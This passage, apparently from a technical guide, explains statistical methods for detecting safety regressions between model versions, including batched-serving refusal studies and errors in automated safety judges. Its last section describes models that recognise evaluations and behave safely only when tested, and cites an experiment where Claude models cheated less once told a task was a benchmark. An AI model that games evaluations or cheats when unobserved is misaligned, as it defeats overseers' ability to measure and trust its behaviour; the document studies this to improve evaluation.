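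Improvements can't offset regressions in the last two tests as they do in the pooled test. The largest-drop test uses only the worst category. In Fisher's method, a category that improved has a p-value near 1, whose logarithm is near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the total and can't reduce it. For the self-harm example, the pooled test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.056, the largest-drop test gives 0.0008 and Fisher's method gives 0.004.

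The most powerful test depends on how the damage is spread across benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 benchmarks at a time. The pooled test did best when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the largest-drop test did best when only one did. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases. A regression in a single benchmark also became harder to detect as they added unaffected ones.

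In one of the study's real comparisons, storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 8 bits produced 577 worsening flips and 549 improving ones over six benchmarks, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, there were 17 worsening flips and only 4 improving ones, while the much larger MMLU-Pro had a net gain of 25 answers. The other two tests, however, each gave a p-value of about 0.013. This evidence isn't conclusive. Acting on any of the three tests can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%, so a cautious reader would triple the p-value to 0.04, and the study also tested many other variants.

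Besides its power to detect widespread damage, another advantage of the pooled test is that its result doesn't depend on how the developer defines the categories. With the other two tests, a developer who dislikes the result has a reason to redefine the categories, because doing so can change it.

### Testing whether the changes differ

A heterogeneity test asks whether the update affected all categories equally. It compares each category's net change d_j, with standard error s_j, to their average d̄, which gives more weight to the precise estimates:

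Q = Σ (d_j − d̄)²/s_j².

If the true changes are all equal, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the changes for self-harm and the other subjects differ by 7.25 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so Q is about 11 and the p-value is about 0.001. The approximation is less reliable when any category has very few flips, and an exact or simulated test is then safer.

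This kind of test works well when opposite changes leave the average at zero. Gringras used a similar one on the sycophancy results and found that the scaffolds' effects differed between models, with a p-value below 10⁻³². But a significant result doesn't mean that anything got worse. An update that improves one category by 1 point and another by 8 can also produce a significant result, so the developer still has to look at each category.

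Multilevel models estimate all the categories together, treating the true changes as draws from a common distribution. They pull each measured change towards the average because an extreme measurement is likely to be partly luck. If the true changes have a standard deviation of τ, the model multiplies the distance between the average and a measured change with standard error s by τ²/(τ² + s²). Suppose τ is 2 points and the average is the observed 1.2. The self-harm change has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so its distance from the average roughly halves, and the estimate falls from 7 points to 4. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, which still excludes zero.

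The method is useful when there are many small categories, because it uses data from the other categories to improve noisy estimates. It is less suitable when an update damages one category and leaves the others untouched. The estimated size of a typical change is then small, so the model can shrink the one real regression too far. Two or three categories provide too little information to estimate τ.

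### False alarms from searching subgroups

A developer who checks enough subgroups will probably find an apparent regression even if the update changed nothing. With 20 independent categories tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64%. Small categories can also show large changes by chance. In Xu and Wu's breakdown by discipline, the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 lowered accuracy by 27.5 points in military science and raised it by 24 points in law, but those disciplines had only four and six questions, respectively.

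The objection is correct, which is why the search should follow rules. The first rule is to fix the categories before seeing the results. Predicting the direction of each change in advance is much harder. Gringras registered four predictions about how scaffolds would affect particular benchmarks, and only one held. A developer is better off listing every category that matters and testing each for a regression than guessing which one will get worse.

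The second is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by that number. If self-harm was one of ten categories fixed in advance, its p-value of 0.0013 becomes 0.013 and remains significant. If the developer found it after trying 50 ways of dividing the prompts, the p-value becomes 0.065 and is no longer significant. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 5%/k, the next with 5%/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

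Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which suits a decision to block a release. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, usually to 5%. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 5% × i/k and flags every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This suits a long list of leads that someone will investigate, and Xu and Wu used it for their hundreds of individual questions.

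If self-harm looks worse, the strongest check is to write new self-harm prompts, run both versions on them and do a single test, which needs no correction. The new result will probably be smaller, because the developer chose to retest self-harm partly because the first result was extreme. Mitra and Mahmud found similar shrinkage in 17 rewritten prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to choose the rewrites, but by 5.2 points on held-out questions. The developer should therefore plan for a smaller effect than first observed. If 9% of self-harm labels flip, as in the example, detecting a true rise of 4 points with 80% power takes about 440 new prompts.

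### The cost in power

Splitting the prompts makes each test weaker, so a null result in every category is weak evidence that no category got worse. Suppose the 1,000 prompts form ten equal categories and the developer corrects for ten tests. At a rate of 48 flips per 1,000 prompts, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) rises from 1.9 points for the whole set to about 8 points for each category. Lowering it to 1.9 points in every category would take about 1,700 prompts per category, or 17,000 in all. Gringras calculated that 500 cases could reveal a drop of about 5.8 points from a baseline of 90% for one model, scaffold and benchmark, without allowing for pairing or multiple tests.

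Developers can keep the MDE in each category lower by using a few broad categories, though opposite changes can then cancel within a category. They can also include more prompts from the categories where a regression would do the most harm. If the example had 500 self-harm prompts and 500 others, the MDE for self-harm alone would fall from 5.9 points to 3.8. The developer could still estimate the net change for the original mix of prompts by weighting the self-harm change at 20% and the change on the other prompts at 80%. This would raise the standard error of that estimate only from 0.69 to 0.74 points.

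## A null average with mostly unsafe flips: the batched-serving studies

A null average can come from a few flips that nearly all go the same way, as well as from many flips in opposite directions. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of whether a model responds less safely when a server handles several requests at once, and one of them produced this pattern. It is a workshop paper by a single independent researcher, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, and most of the models are small open-weight ones with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The project's longer published technical reports include the flip counts, so readers can redo the tests.

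### Why batching can change a response

Batching means running several users' requests through a model together, which lets a graphics chip handle far more requests per second. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on a laptop and measured about 1.8 requests per second one at a time and 47.5 in batches of 32. Most developers test safety one prompt at a time and then serve the model in batches. This changes the serving setup, so it is a kind of model update.

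The same prompt can get different responses depending on the size of the batch it is processed in, even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the highest-scoring next word. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Batch size can change how the chip groups its sums, which slightly changes the scores of possible next words. If "I" (as in "I can't help") and "Sure" are almost tied as the first word, this change can turn a refusal into an answer.

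Most changes in wording don't affect the safety label. On 187 prompts chosen partly because they were borderline, batching changed the text of 7% to 11% of responses but only 1.7% of the safety labels.

### The composition study

If the content of one request in a batch affected the model's responses to the others, an attacker might weaken its refusals to other users by flooding a shared server with jailbreaks. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) tested this by running 468 safety prompts through three models, first alone and then alongside seven other requests. There were five conditions: the solo runs, and batches in which the other seven requests were all harmless, all jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or all requests that models normally refuse.

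The study produced 14,250 records, of which 7,020 belong to this main comparison. The others cover school-style questions, the timing of requests and different ways of forming batches. The study used text-matching rules to label the responses. An appendix to Kadadekar's paper mentions a language model as judge, but the technical report says none was run. Only 220 of the 468 prompts were harmful requests or jailbreaks. The rest tested for social bias or common misconceptions, so an "unsafe" label could also mean a biased or false answer.

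The unsafe rate was 25.9% for solo prompts and between 26.4% and 26.6% in the four kinds of batch. The study found no significant aggregate effect and gave its minimum detectable effect (MDE) as 4.7 points. But most of the flips were toward unsafe responses. Each pair in this table gives the number of worsening flips, then the number of improving ones.

| Other requests in the batch | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | All three | Exact two-sided p, all three |
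|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmless | 3 to 1 | 2 to 0 | 3 to 0 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 7 jailbreaks | 1 to 1 | 4 to 0 | 4 to 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 4 harmless, 3 jailbreaks | 2 to 0 | 4 to 0 | 5 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 0.006 |
| 7 normally refused | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 3 | 0.23 |

In the first three kinds of batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards unsafe, which is the figure Kadadekar highlights. With the fourth kind included, the count is 36 of 42. The project withdrew the first version of its technical report because it had called the result a "clean null" and left out the direction of the flips.

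### The same test on split and pooled counts

The exact McNemar test is a binomial test on the direction of the flips, so the two must give the same p-value on the same counts. For 11 flips in one direction and 1 in the other, that p-value is 0.006. It therefore seems contradictory that McNemar's test was not significant while a binomial test showed a significant lean.

The results differ because the study ran its McNemar tests on each model separately. It made 21 comparisons, seven per model, of which four were between solo and batched responses and three between kinds of batch. The 12 flips in the mixed batches split by model into 2 to 0, 4 to 0 and 5 to 1, with p-values of 0.50, 0.125 and 0.22. Only two of the 21 comparisons had at least six flips, the minimum for significance in a two-sided exact test, so the other 19 could not have been significant even if every flip had been towards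 unsafe.

The study then corrected for running 21 tests, but this didn't change any verdicts because the lowest uncorrected p-value was 0.125. With the correction, the first test would have needed at least ten flips, all in one direction, to be significant.

Another of the study's analyses combined the three models, but it compared only their totals and ignored which prompts had flipped. It estimated an odds ratio of 1.03 between solo and jailbreak batches, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.16. The direction test was more sensitive because it combined the models and kept each prompt's results paired.

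The stated MDE has the same weakness. It matches the unpaired formula, 2.80 × √(2 × 0.737 × 0.263/1,404), where 0.737 is the assumed safe rate and 1,404 is the number of prompts times the number of models. With 12 flips, the paired formula gives 2.80 × √12/1,404, or about 0.7 points. The paired formula is only approximate with so few flips, but the result suggests that the pooled comparison was nearly seven times as sensitive as the study reported.

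So the aggregate result and the lean are compatible. In the mixed batches, the unsafe rate rose by 0.7 points, and the flip counts give a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.2 points. A rise of that size is far below 4.7 points, but a paired test on the pooled data can detect it. (The technical report gives similar paired intervals for all four kinds of batch, each excluding zero. It describes them as 95% intervals, but their widths fit 90%. At 95%, the interval for batches of normally refused requests includes zero.)

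"28 of 31" also makes the change look larger than it was, because far more responses were safe to begin with and could become unsafe. Across the three kinds of batch, 28 of 3,120 initially safe labels flipped (0.9%), as did 3 of 1,092 initially unsafe ones (0.3%). Safe labels were therefore about three times as likely to flip, although there were about nine times as many flips from safe to unsafe as the reverse. The net rise in unsafe labels is the same either way. But in the mixed batches, roughly two thirds of the rise came from the questions about bias and misconceptions, and only about four responses came from harmful requests and jailbreaks.

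### Whether the 31 flips are independent

Kadadekar gives a 95% interval of 75% to 97% for the share of flips towards unsafe. That calculation treats the 31 flips as independent, but all three kinds of batch used the same prompts and the same solo responses. If a model only just refused a prompt that was run alone, that prompt could flip in all three and count three times.

The comparisons between kinds of batch show that many of the 31 flips were repeats on the same prompts. For example, all of Llama 3.2 1B's flips in the jailbreak and mixed batches were on prompts that also flipped in the harmless batches, so its eight flips involve only four prompts. Counting each prompt once per model leaves between 15 and 19 flips across the three models. Two of these were towards safe and the other 13 to 17 towards unsafe, which gives an exact p-value between 0.0007 and 0.007.

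Even with the repeats removed, flips can lean towards unsafe when batching has no systematic effect, because each prompt had three chances to differ from its solo response. Suppose a model refuses a borderline prompt 90% of the time, whether it runs alone or in a batch. The chance of an unsafe flip, meaning a solo refusal followed by at least one answer in three batches, is 24%. The chance of a safe flip, meaning a solo answer followed by at least one refusal, is 10%. Comparing solo responses with only one kind of batch avoids this bias.

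Of the four separate tests in the table, only the 11-to-1 result is significant after correction for running four tests. According to the technical report, Holm's method would also keep the 9-to-1 result, but that result's p-value of 0.021 is above the required 0.0167. Even the corrected result overstates the evidence, because the project added the direction tests only after seeing the lean toward unsafe flips. The four tests also share their solo responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate experiments would be. Because the three models answered the same prompts, one unusual prompt could have affected more than one model.

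The comparisons between kinds of batch answer the original question about attackers. Across all three models, they produced 14 flips in one direction and 12 in the other, which gives no sign that the content of neighbouring requests mattered. If the lean toward unsafe flips is real, it therefore comes from batching itself.

### What weakened the alarm

The study sent the eight requests together, but the server decided when to process each one. Banterhearts Research Lab confirmed the intended batch for only 2,466 of 11,151 observations (22.1%). If the others ran alone, they diluted any effect by a factor of about 4.5, so an MDE of 0.7 points would correspond to about 3 points for prompts that were batched. The low confirmation rate weakens the null result. It also weakens the claim that batching caused the flips, because the project did not analyse the confirmed observations separately.

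Another problem is that some of the flips may be scoring artefacts. In an earlier study of the same three models, with 31,410 records, batching changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on knowledge and reasoning questions. One person later reviewed 63 rows where the safety label seemed to have changed and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were artefacts of the scoring, such as a refusal in different words. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) gives a corrected rate of about 0.16%, which is 17/63 of a raw rate of 0.6%. Starting from 0.51% would give 0.14%. If the same share of the composition study's 31 flips were real, about eight would remain, but nobody has published a similar review of those flips.

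Scoring errors can also make flips lean in one direction. The scoring rules searched for phrases such as "I can't" but did not recognise a curly apostrophe, so they labelled some refusals as compliance. In the earlier study, this bug produced five false flips towards unsafe, all from one prompt. Correcting it reduced the unsafe flips from 31 to 26, compared with 18 safe flips, and raised the p-value from 0.09 to 0.29.

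The direction of the flips also differed between studies, even for the same model. Llama 3.2 3B had ten worsening flips and no improving ones in the three kinds of batch that Kadadekar highlights. In the earlier study, it had eight worsening flips and nine improving.

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), a much larger extension covering 15 models, found the opposite lean, with 159 flips towards refusal and 81 away from it. The p-value of about one in a million also overstates the certainty, because the study compared each solo response with responses at up to five larger batch sizes, so one borderline prompt could flip several times. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that batching makes models less safe. The project suggests that smaller models may lean towards unsafe flips, but it has not tested this directly.

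The extension also corrected an earlier finding that batching affected safety more than other abilities. Across the 15 models, batching changed 0.75% of safety labels and 0.80% of the others. Safety flip rates ranged from zero for TinyLlama to 2.39% for Phi-2. Models whose wording changed most often under batching also tended to have the most safety flips, with a correlation of 0.91. A developer could therefore screen for the problem by comparing solo and batched outputs before paying for labels.

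### The kernel test

The fourth study tested the rounding explanation directly. vLLM, the serving software in these studies, has an optional setting that uses batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Batch-invariant kernels do each request's sums in the same order whatever the batch size.

Kadadekar took 55 cases in which batching had appeared to change the label and reran them on an H100 GPU. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 responses changed in wording, while the batch-invariant kernels produced no changes in either. Both runs used the same prompts, models and hardware, so this is strong evidence that rounding caused the 22 flips. The test doesn't show how common such flips are, because it used only cases that had already flipped once.

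In the standard run on the new chip, 22 of the 55 cases flipped, and only 15 of those flipped in their original direction. The prompts were evidently borderline, but the direction in which a borderline prompt flips seems to depend partly on the hardware.

Batch-invariant kernels make a server slower. The project estimates that deterministic serving reduces a server's output by about a third, and concludes that this is too much for most uses given how rare the flips are. Other serving choices can affect safety far more. In the replication on borderline prompts, Qwen2.5 1.5B's average safety score on 55 prompts was 0.80 with weights stored at about 8 bits and 0.20 at about 2 bits.

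### Reporting a lean and testing it again

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that the service will use, and reporting the direction of rare flips separately from the aggregate result. The case supports both recommendations. For the mixed batches, a developer could report that 11 labels worsened and 1 improved in 1,404 comparisons, and that the unsafe rate rose by 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.2. Readers would then see that most flips were unsafe and that the overall change was small. They would miss the first fact if the report said only "No significant effect, with an MDE of 4.7 points", and the second if it said only "90% of flips were unsafe".

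Kadadekar's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* uses similar reporting for a different serving change, storing the model's cache in the 8-bit format FP8. The label did not change in any of the 8,976 paired comparisons on harmful prompts. All the flips were on harmless prompts, 91% of them in Qwen models, which became slightly more likely to refuse. Reporting the two kinds of prompt separately shows that the change led to unnecessary refusals, with no sign of more harmful answers.

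The composition study's lean towards unsafe needs a new test before anyone generalises from it. According to the project's own synthesis, it may not replicate. A new study should plan for a weaker lean than the first one found. If 75% of flips are truly towards unsafe, a two-sided exact test needs about 30 independent flips for 80% power. Getting 30 flips at the composition study's rate would take about 4,000 comparisons, or roughly 1,300 new prompts on each of three models with one kind of batch. If only real changes in behaviour count, and they occur at a rate of 0.16%, it would take nearly 19,000 comparisons. The server would also have to record which requests it processed together, and more than one person should review the flipped responses without knowing which came from a batch.

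## Errors in the labels and randomness in the outputs

In the batching studies, a reviewer accepted only 17 of 63 apparent changes in safety labels as real changes in behaviour. Judges make mistakes, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt even when its developer has changed nothing. Both problems make a real regression harder to find, and some judging errors can hide a regression completely or make one appear where none exists.

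### How an imperfect judge shrinks a real change

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. If θ is the true unsafe rate, the judge will on average report

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term is the unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this relationship and the formula for reversing it, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the judge has the same error rates for both versions, subtracting the old rate from the new one leaves

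observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose a judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so J is 0.78. In the 1,000-prompt example, it would catch 32 of the old version's 40 unsafe responses and wrongly flag about 19 safe ones, for an observed rate of 5.1%. The new version's observed rate would be 6.1%, so the true rise of 1.2 points would appear as about 0.9.

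The errors also add flips. Suppose the judge errs independently on each response. When both versions respond safely, their labels differ if the judge raises a false alarm on exactly one of the two responses. This has a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, which means nearly 40 extra flips per 1,000 such prompts, split evenly between the two directions. The same calculation for the other prompts gives these expected results:

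| | 48-flip result, correct labels | With judge errors | 20-flip result, correct labels | With judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 48 | 81 | 20 | 64 |
| Net change | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 3.0 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| p-value | 0.083 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| MDE, as a true rise | 1.9 points | 3.2 points | 1.25 points | 2.9 points |

The 20-flip result was good evidence of a regression, but labeling errors from a fairly accurate judge turned it into a null result. To restore the original minimum detectable effect (MDE), the developer would need almost three times as many prompts in the 48-flip case and more than five times as many in the 20-flip case.

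Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most responses are safe, so the judge has many more chances to flag a safe response by mistake than to miss an unsafe one. In the 48-flip case, raising specificity by one point, to 99%, would lower the MDE from 3.2 points to 2.8, while raising sensitivity by ten points, to 90%, would lower it only to 2.9.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic when the two versions respond in nearly the same words, because the judge will tend to make the same mistake on both, which doesn't cause a flip. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that language models acting as safety judges can be inconsistent across repeated runs of the same task, so even identical responses can get different labels.

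### Correcting the estimate and checking the flips

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct the observed rate. For a comparison between two versions with equal error rates, this means dividing both the observed change and its standard error by J, which turns 0.94 points back into 1.2 but leaves the p-value the same. The p-value rises if the developer has only estimated J and allows for that uncertainty. The correction removes the bias from the estimate but can't recover the lost power.

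The correction also fails when the judge finds nothing, because an observed rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of output from AI agents that handle transactions, in which an automated judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a safety judge had 20% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a true rise of 1.2 points would appear as a rise of about 0.2 points.

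Having people check the flips is more effective. In the 20-flip case, reviewers could relabel both responses to each of the 64 prompts on which the judge's labels differ, which requires 128 human labels. If the reviewers are accurate, this removes the false flips and leaves about 13 worsening flips and 3 improving ones. McNemar's statistic then rises from 1.4 to 5.7, and the p-value falls from 0.24 to 0.017. The reviewers should not know which version wrote which response.

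Reviewers who check only the flips will miss unsafe responses on prompts where the judge labelled both versions' responses safe, so they also need to check a sample of those prompts. A small random sample of responses gives only an imprecise estimate of the judge's sensitivity, though. If 4% of responses are unsafe, a sample of 300 would include only about 12 unsafe ones, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

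### When the judge treats the versions differently

The analysis so far assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions, but an update can change the judge's accuracy by changing how the model writes. Suppose the old version refuses with "I can't help with that", while the new one expresses sympathy and suggests something safer. A judge that relies on familiar refusal phrases may label the new refusals unsafe. If the new version instead adds a warning before giving harmful instructions, the judge may mistake the response for a refusal.

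Small differences in the judge's accuracy can change the result. In the 1,000-prompt example, the regression disappears from the totals if the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% on the old version to 62% on the new one, because the judge then flags about 51 responses from each. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the responses could raise a safety judge's false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses it misses, by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. That is more than the 18-point fall in sensitivity needed here.

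Unequal judge errors can create a false regression even more easily. Suppose both versions have a true unsafe rate of 4.0%, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the old version and 97% on the new one. The unsafe rate will appear to rise by 0.96 points, almost exactly the apparent rise that the real 1.2-point increase produced when the judge's errors were equal. Adding prompts makes the mistake more convincing, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. This false regression would usually not be significant with 1,000 prompts, but with 10,000 it would typically be about four standard errors from zero.

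Judges are least dependable on responses to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average in adversarial evaluations. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the kind of harmful behaviour and the model under test, which changes with an update. High overall agreement with people is also limited evidence that a judge is reliable, since *Safer or Luckier?* found that judges that agree with people more often are not necessarily less sensitive to superficial features of the text.

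*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can reverse a comparison between two models. The questions had known answers, so the judges' labels could be checked against the truth. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

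Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge's labels to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true lead.

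Fiedler advises developers to estimate J separately for each model and to report the difference with a confidence interval. A large difference is a warning, but the comparison can be wrong even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen was compatible with zero, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, yet the same judge's labels showed a significant gap of 4.6 points. Two versions of one model will usually write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, but developers are looking for regressions smaller than these errors.

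Even when the model has not been updated, the choice of judge can determine what a study finds. Gringras reports that replacing the study's language-model judge with a rule based on refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Ten updates and twelve judges

A developer who tests an update with a single judge can't see how much the verdict depends on that judge. Han, Jung and Lee varied the judge in *SURE*, a protocol presented at ICML in 2026. The protocol fixes the prompts and judging rules in advance, then applies an exact paired test to the labels. It returns a decision to release the update, block it or escalate it for further review, with a record of the flip counts and the assumptions about the judge.

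They ran the test on ten pairs of model versions with twelve judging policies, each using a single judge. It blocked the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Depending on the pair, between 0 and 11 of the 12 policies led to a block.

That range partly reflects real differences between the ten updates, since some were presumably worse than others. But the judges also often disagreed. No pair had more than 11 blocks, so the 56 blocks must involve at least six pairs, and each of those updates would have passed under at least one policy. For most of the ten updates, then, a developer could have got either verdict by choosing a different judge. The choice of statistical test hardly mattered, since alternative paired tests agreed with the standard one in 95 of 96 comparisons.

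Five people also labelled 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. Their agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit found some judging policies that were stable but uninformative. In an extreme case, a judge that labelled every response safe would be perfectly consistent and would approve every update.

Agreement between two automated judges has the same weakness, because two judges can agree when they share a blind spot. *Technical Report 148*, from the same series as the batching studies, found a kappa of 0.69 between two general-purpose models used as judges. The project also tried to add two specialist safety classifiers to the comparison, but they measured something different from the general-purpose judges.

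### Responses without a usable label

Some responses get no label, for example because the model stops mid-sentence or ignores the required format, or because a language model acting as judge returns something other than a verdict. *Technical Report 148* could compare its two judges on only 12,809 of 13,724 records, leaving out 6.7%. In the 1,000-prompt example, the new version's unsafe rate is only 5.2%, so missing labels on 6.7% of responses could easily change the result.

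Suppose the judge declines to grade the most harmful responses, including those in 12 of the 30 worsening flips in the 48-flip result. If the developer drops those prompts, 18 worsening and 18 improving flips remain, and the result no longer shows a regression. Counting the ungraded responses as safe has the same effect, while counting them as unsafe restores the original result.

Counting missing labels as unsafe can distort the comparison in either direction, so it is not always the cautious choice. Suppose an update makes the model produce garbled but harmless text, which gets no label, on 12 prompts that the old version handled safely. This rule then creates 12 worsening flips. If the old version gave more garbled responses, the rule can instead hide a regression, because fixing those responses will look like a safety improvement.

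The developer should therefore choose a rule before the run and publish the number of missing labels for each version. They can also calculate the net change twice, once with every missing label counted against the new version and once with every one counted in its favour. If 20 labels are missing for the new version and 5 for the old one, the two results differ by 2.5 points, about twice the regression in the example. Asking a person to label those 25 responses would be better. Gringras treated the handling of missing labels as one of three choices to vary in a planned check of the main analysis, alongside which models and benchmarks to include.

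### Running the same version twice

A rerun control measures how many labels flip when the model has not changed. The developer runs the old version twice on the same prompts, with the same judge, and compares the two sets of labels. In the judge example, independent errors alone would produce about 50 flips per 1,000 prompts on a rerun, which makes the 81 flips between the old and new versions much less striking.

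The developer can also find out where the background flips come from. Judging the same saved responses a second time measures the judge's inconsistency. Generating new responses and judging those measures that inconsistency plus the variation in the model's own output.

Kübler and colleagues ran this kind of control on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Repeating the same command on 25,282 questions flipped 1.31% of the results between correct and incorrect. Running the model on one graphics chip instead of eight flipped 2.40%, switching to an older type of chip flipped 2.73%, and using different serving software flipped 2.76%. None of these changes should affect the model's answers. The flips went almost equally in both directions, so accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, and none of the four tests found a significant loss.

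Accuracy changed more on smaller benchmarks. On one of them, it was 0.53 points higher with the older chips, so a developer with a strict threshold could react to noise. The problem may be worse for models that reason at length before answering. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues that found accuracy differences of up to 9% from changes that should have had no effect.

These results are central to a disagreement over what flips mean. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues examined quantized models that had nearly the same accuracy as the originals but often gave different answers. They concluded that accuracy is a poor way to detect degradation and proposed using the flip rate instead. Kübler and colleagues accept that the flip rate tends to rise with degradation, but object that many flips occur without any change to the model and that a flip rate alone doesn't measure statistical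 uncertainty. They prefer to test whether more answers got worse than got better.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. The FP8 variant of Llama 3.1 8B, which lost no accuracy, flipped at least three times as many results as any of the changes that should have made no difference. So FP8 altered the model's behaviour, as Dutta and colleagues' approach would suggest. In a safety evaluation, a high flip rate with no net change is a reason to check whether the model became safer on some kinds of prompt and less safe on others, but it doesn't establish that the model became less safe.

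A rerun makes that comparison possible because it replaces a fixed threshold, such as 5%, with the background rate for the same model and prompts. In the earlier test of a mixture-of-experts model, the gap between the 28 flips with fewer subnetworks and the 9 on a rerun is about three times its approximate standard error, √(28 + 9), or 6.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. (The approximation treats the two counts as independent, although both comparisons may share a run.)

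A rerun can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. If the judge consistently mislabels the new version's style of refusal, rerunning either version will produce few flips, but the comparison between them will still be wrong.

### One response per prompt

Many evaluations use greedy decoding (temperature zero) and take one response per prompt. This avoids most of the randomness but can hide real changes.

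Cacioli compared the two approaches for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, using 1,997 questions. Ten responses per question at a higher temperature identified 425 questions as reliably changed. Single greedy runs missed 179 of them, or 42%. They also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83, or 25%, showed no reliable change over ten responses. (The paper's abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but the 83 were only about 5% of those.)

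The 42% is probably too high. For this pair of models, Cacioli's method counted a difference of two correct answers in ten as a reliable change, whatever the question's difficulty. If a model has a steady 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. So some of the 179 changes that the greedy runs "missed" were probably noise.

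Cacioli also estimates that three responses per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, which measures how consistently the scores separate easy questions from hard ones. That separation is fairly easy here because many of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. Detecting a change on one borderline question takes more responses.

### Models that recognise tests

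Even with accurate labels and repeated runs, an evaluation only measures how a model behaves while it is being evaluated. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, point out that models often recognise evaluations and occasionally change their behaviour in response. If a new version behaves unsafely only when it does not suspect a test, it can respond safely to every prompt in the evaluation. A paired test then has no worsening flips to count, and adding prompts of the same kind won't produce any. Monitoring the model in use might still catch the regression, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports pre-deployment tests indicating that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

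Partial recognition of tests can also hide a regression. Suppose each version behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. The old version recognises 40% of the prompts and responds unsafely to 5% of the rest, so its measured unsafe rate is 3%. The new version recognises 60% and responds unsafely to 7.5% of the rest, which also gives 3%. The measured rate is unchanged, although the unsafe rate in real use has risen by half, from 5% to 7.5%.

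*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but hardly affected Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one without the line, but the improvement appeared to be 46 points when the line was included.

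Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved as agents in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in production, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. However, correctly describing what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate substantially, and an incorrect description shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. An update that changes how a model interprets the test could therefore create a false regression as well as hide a real one.

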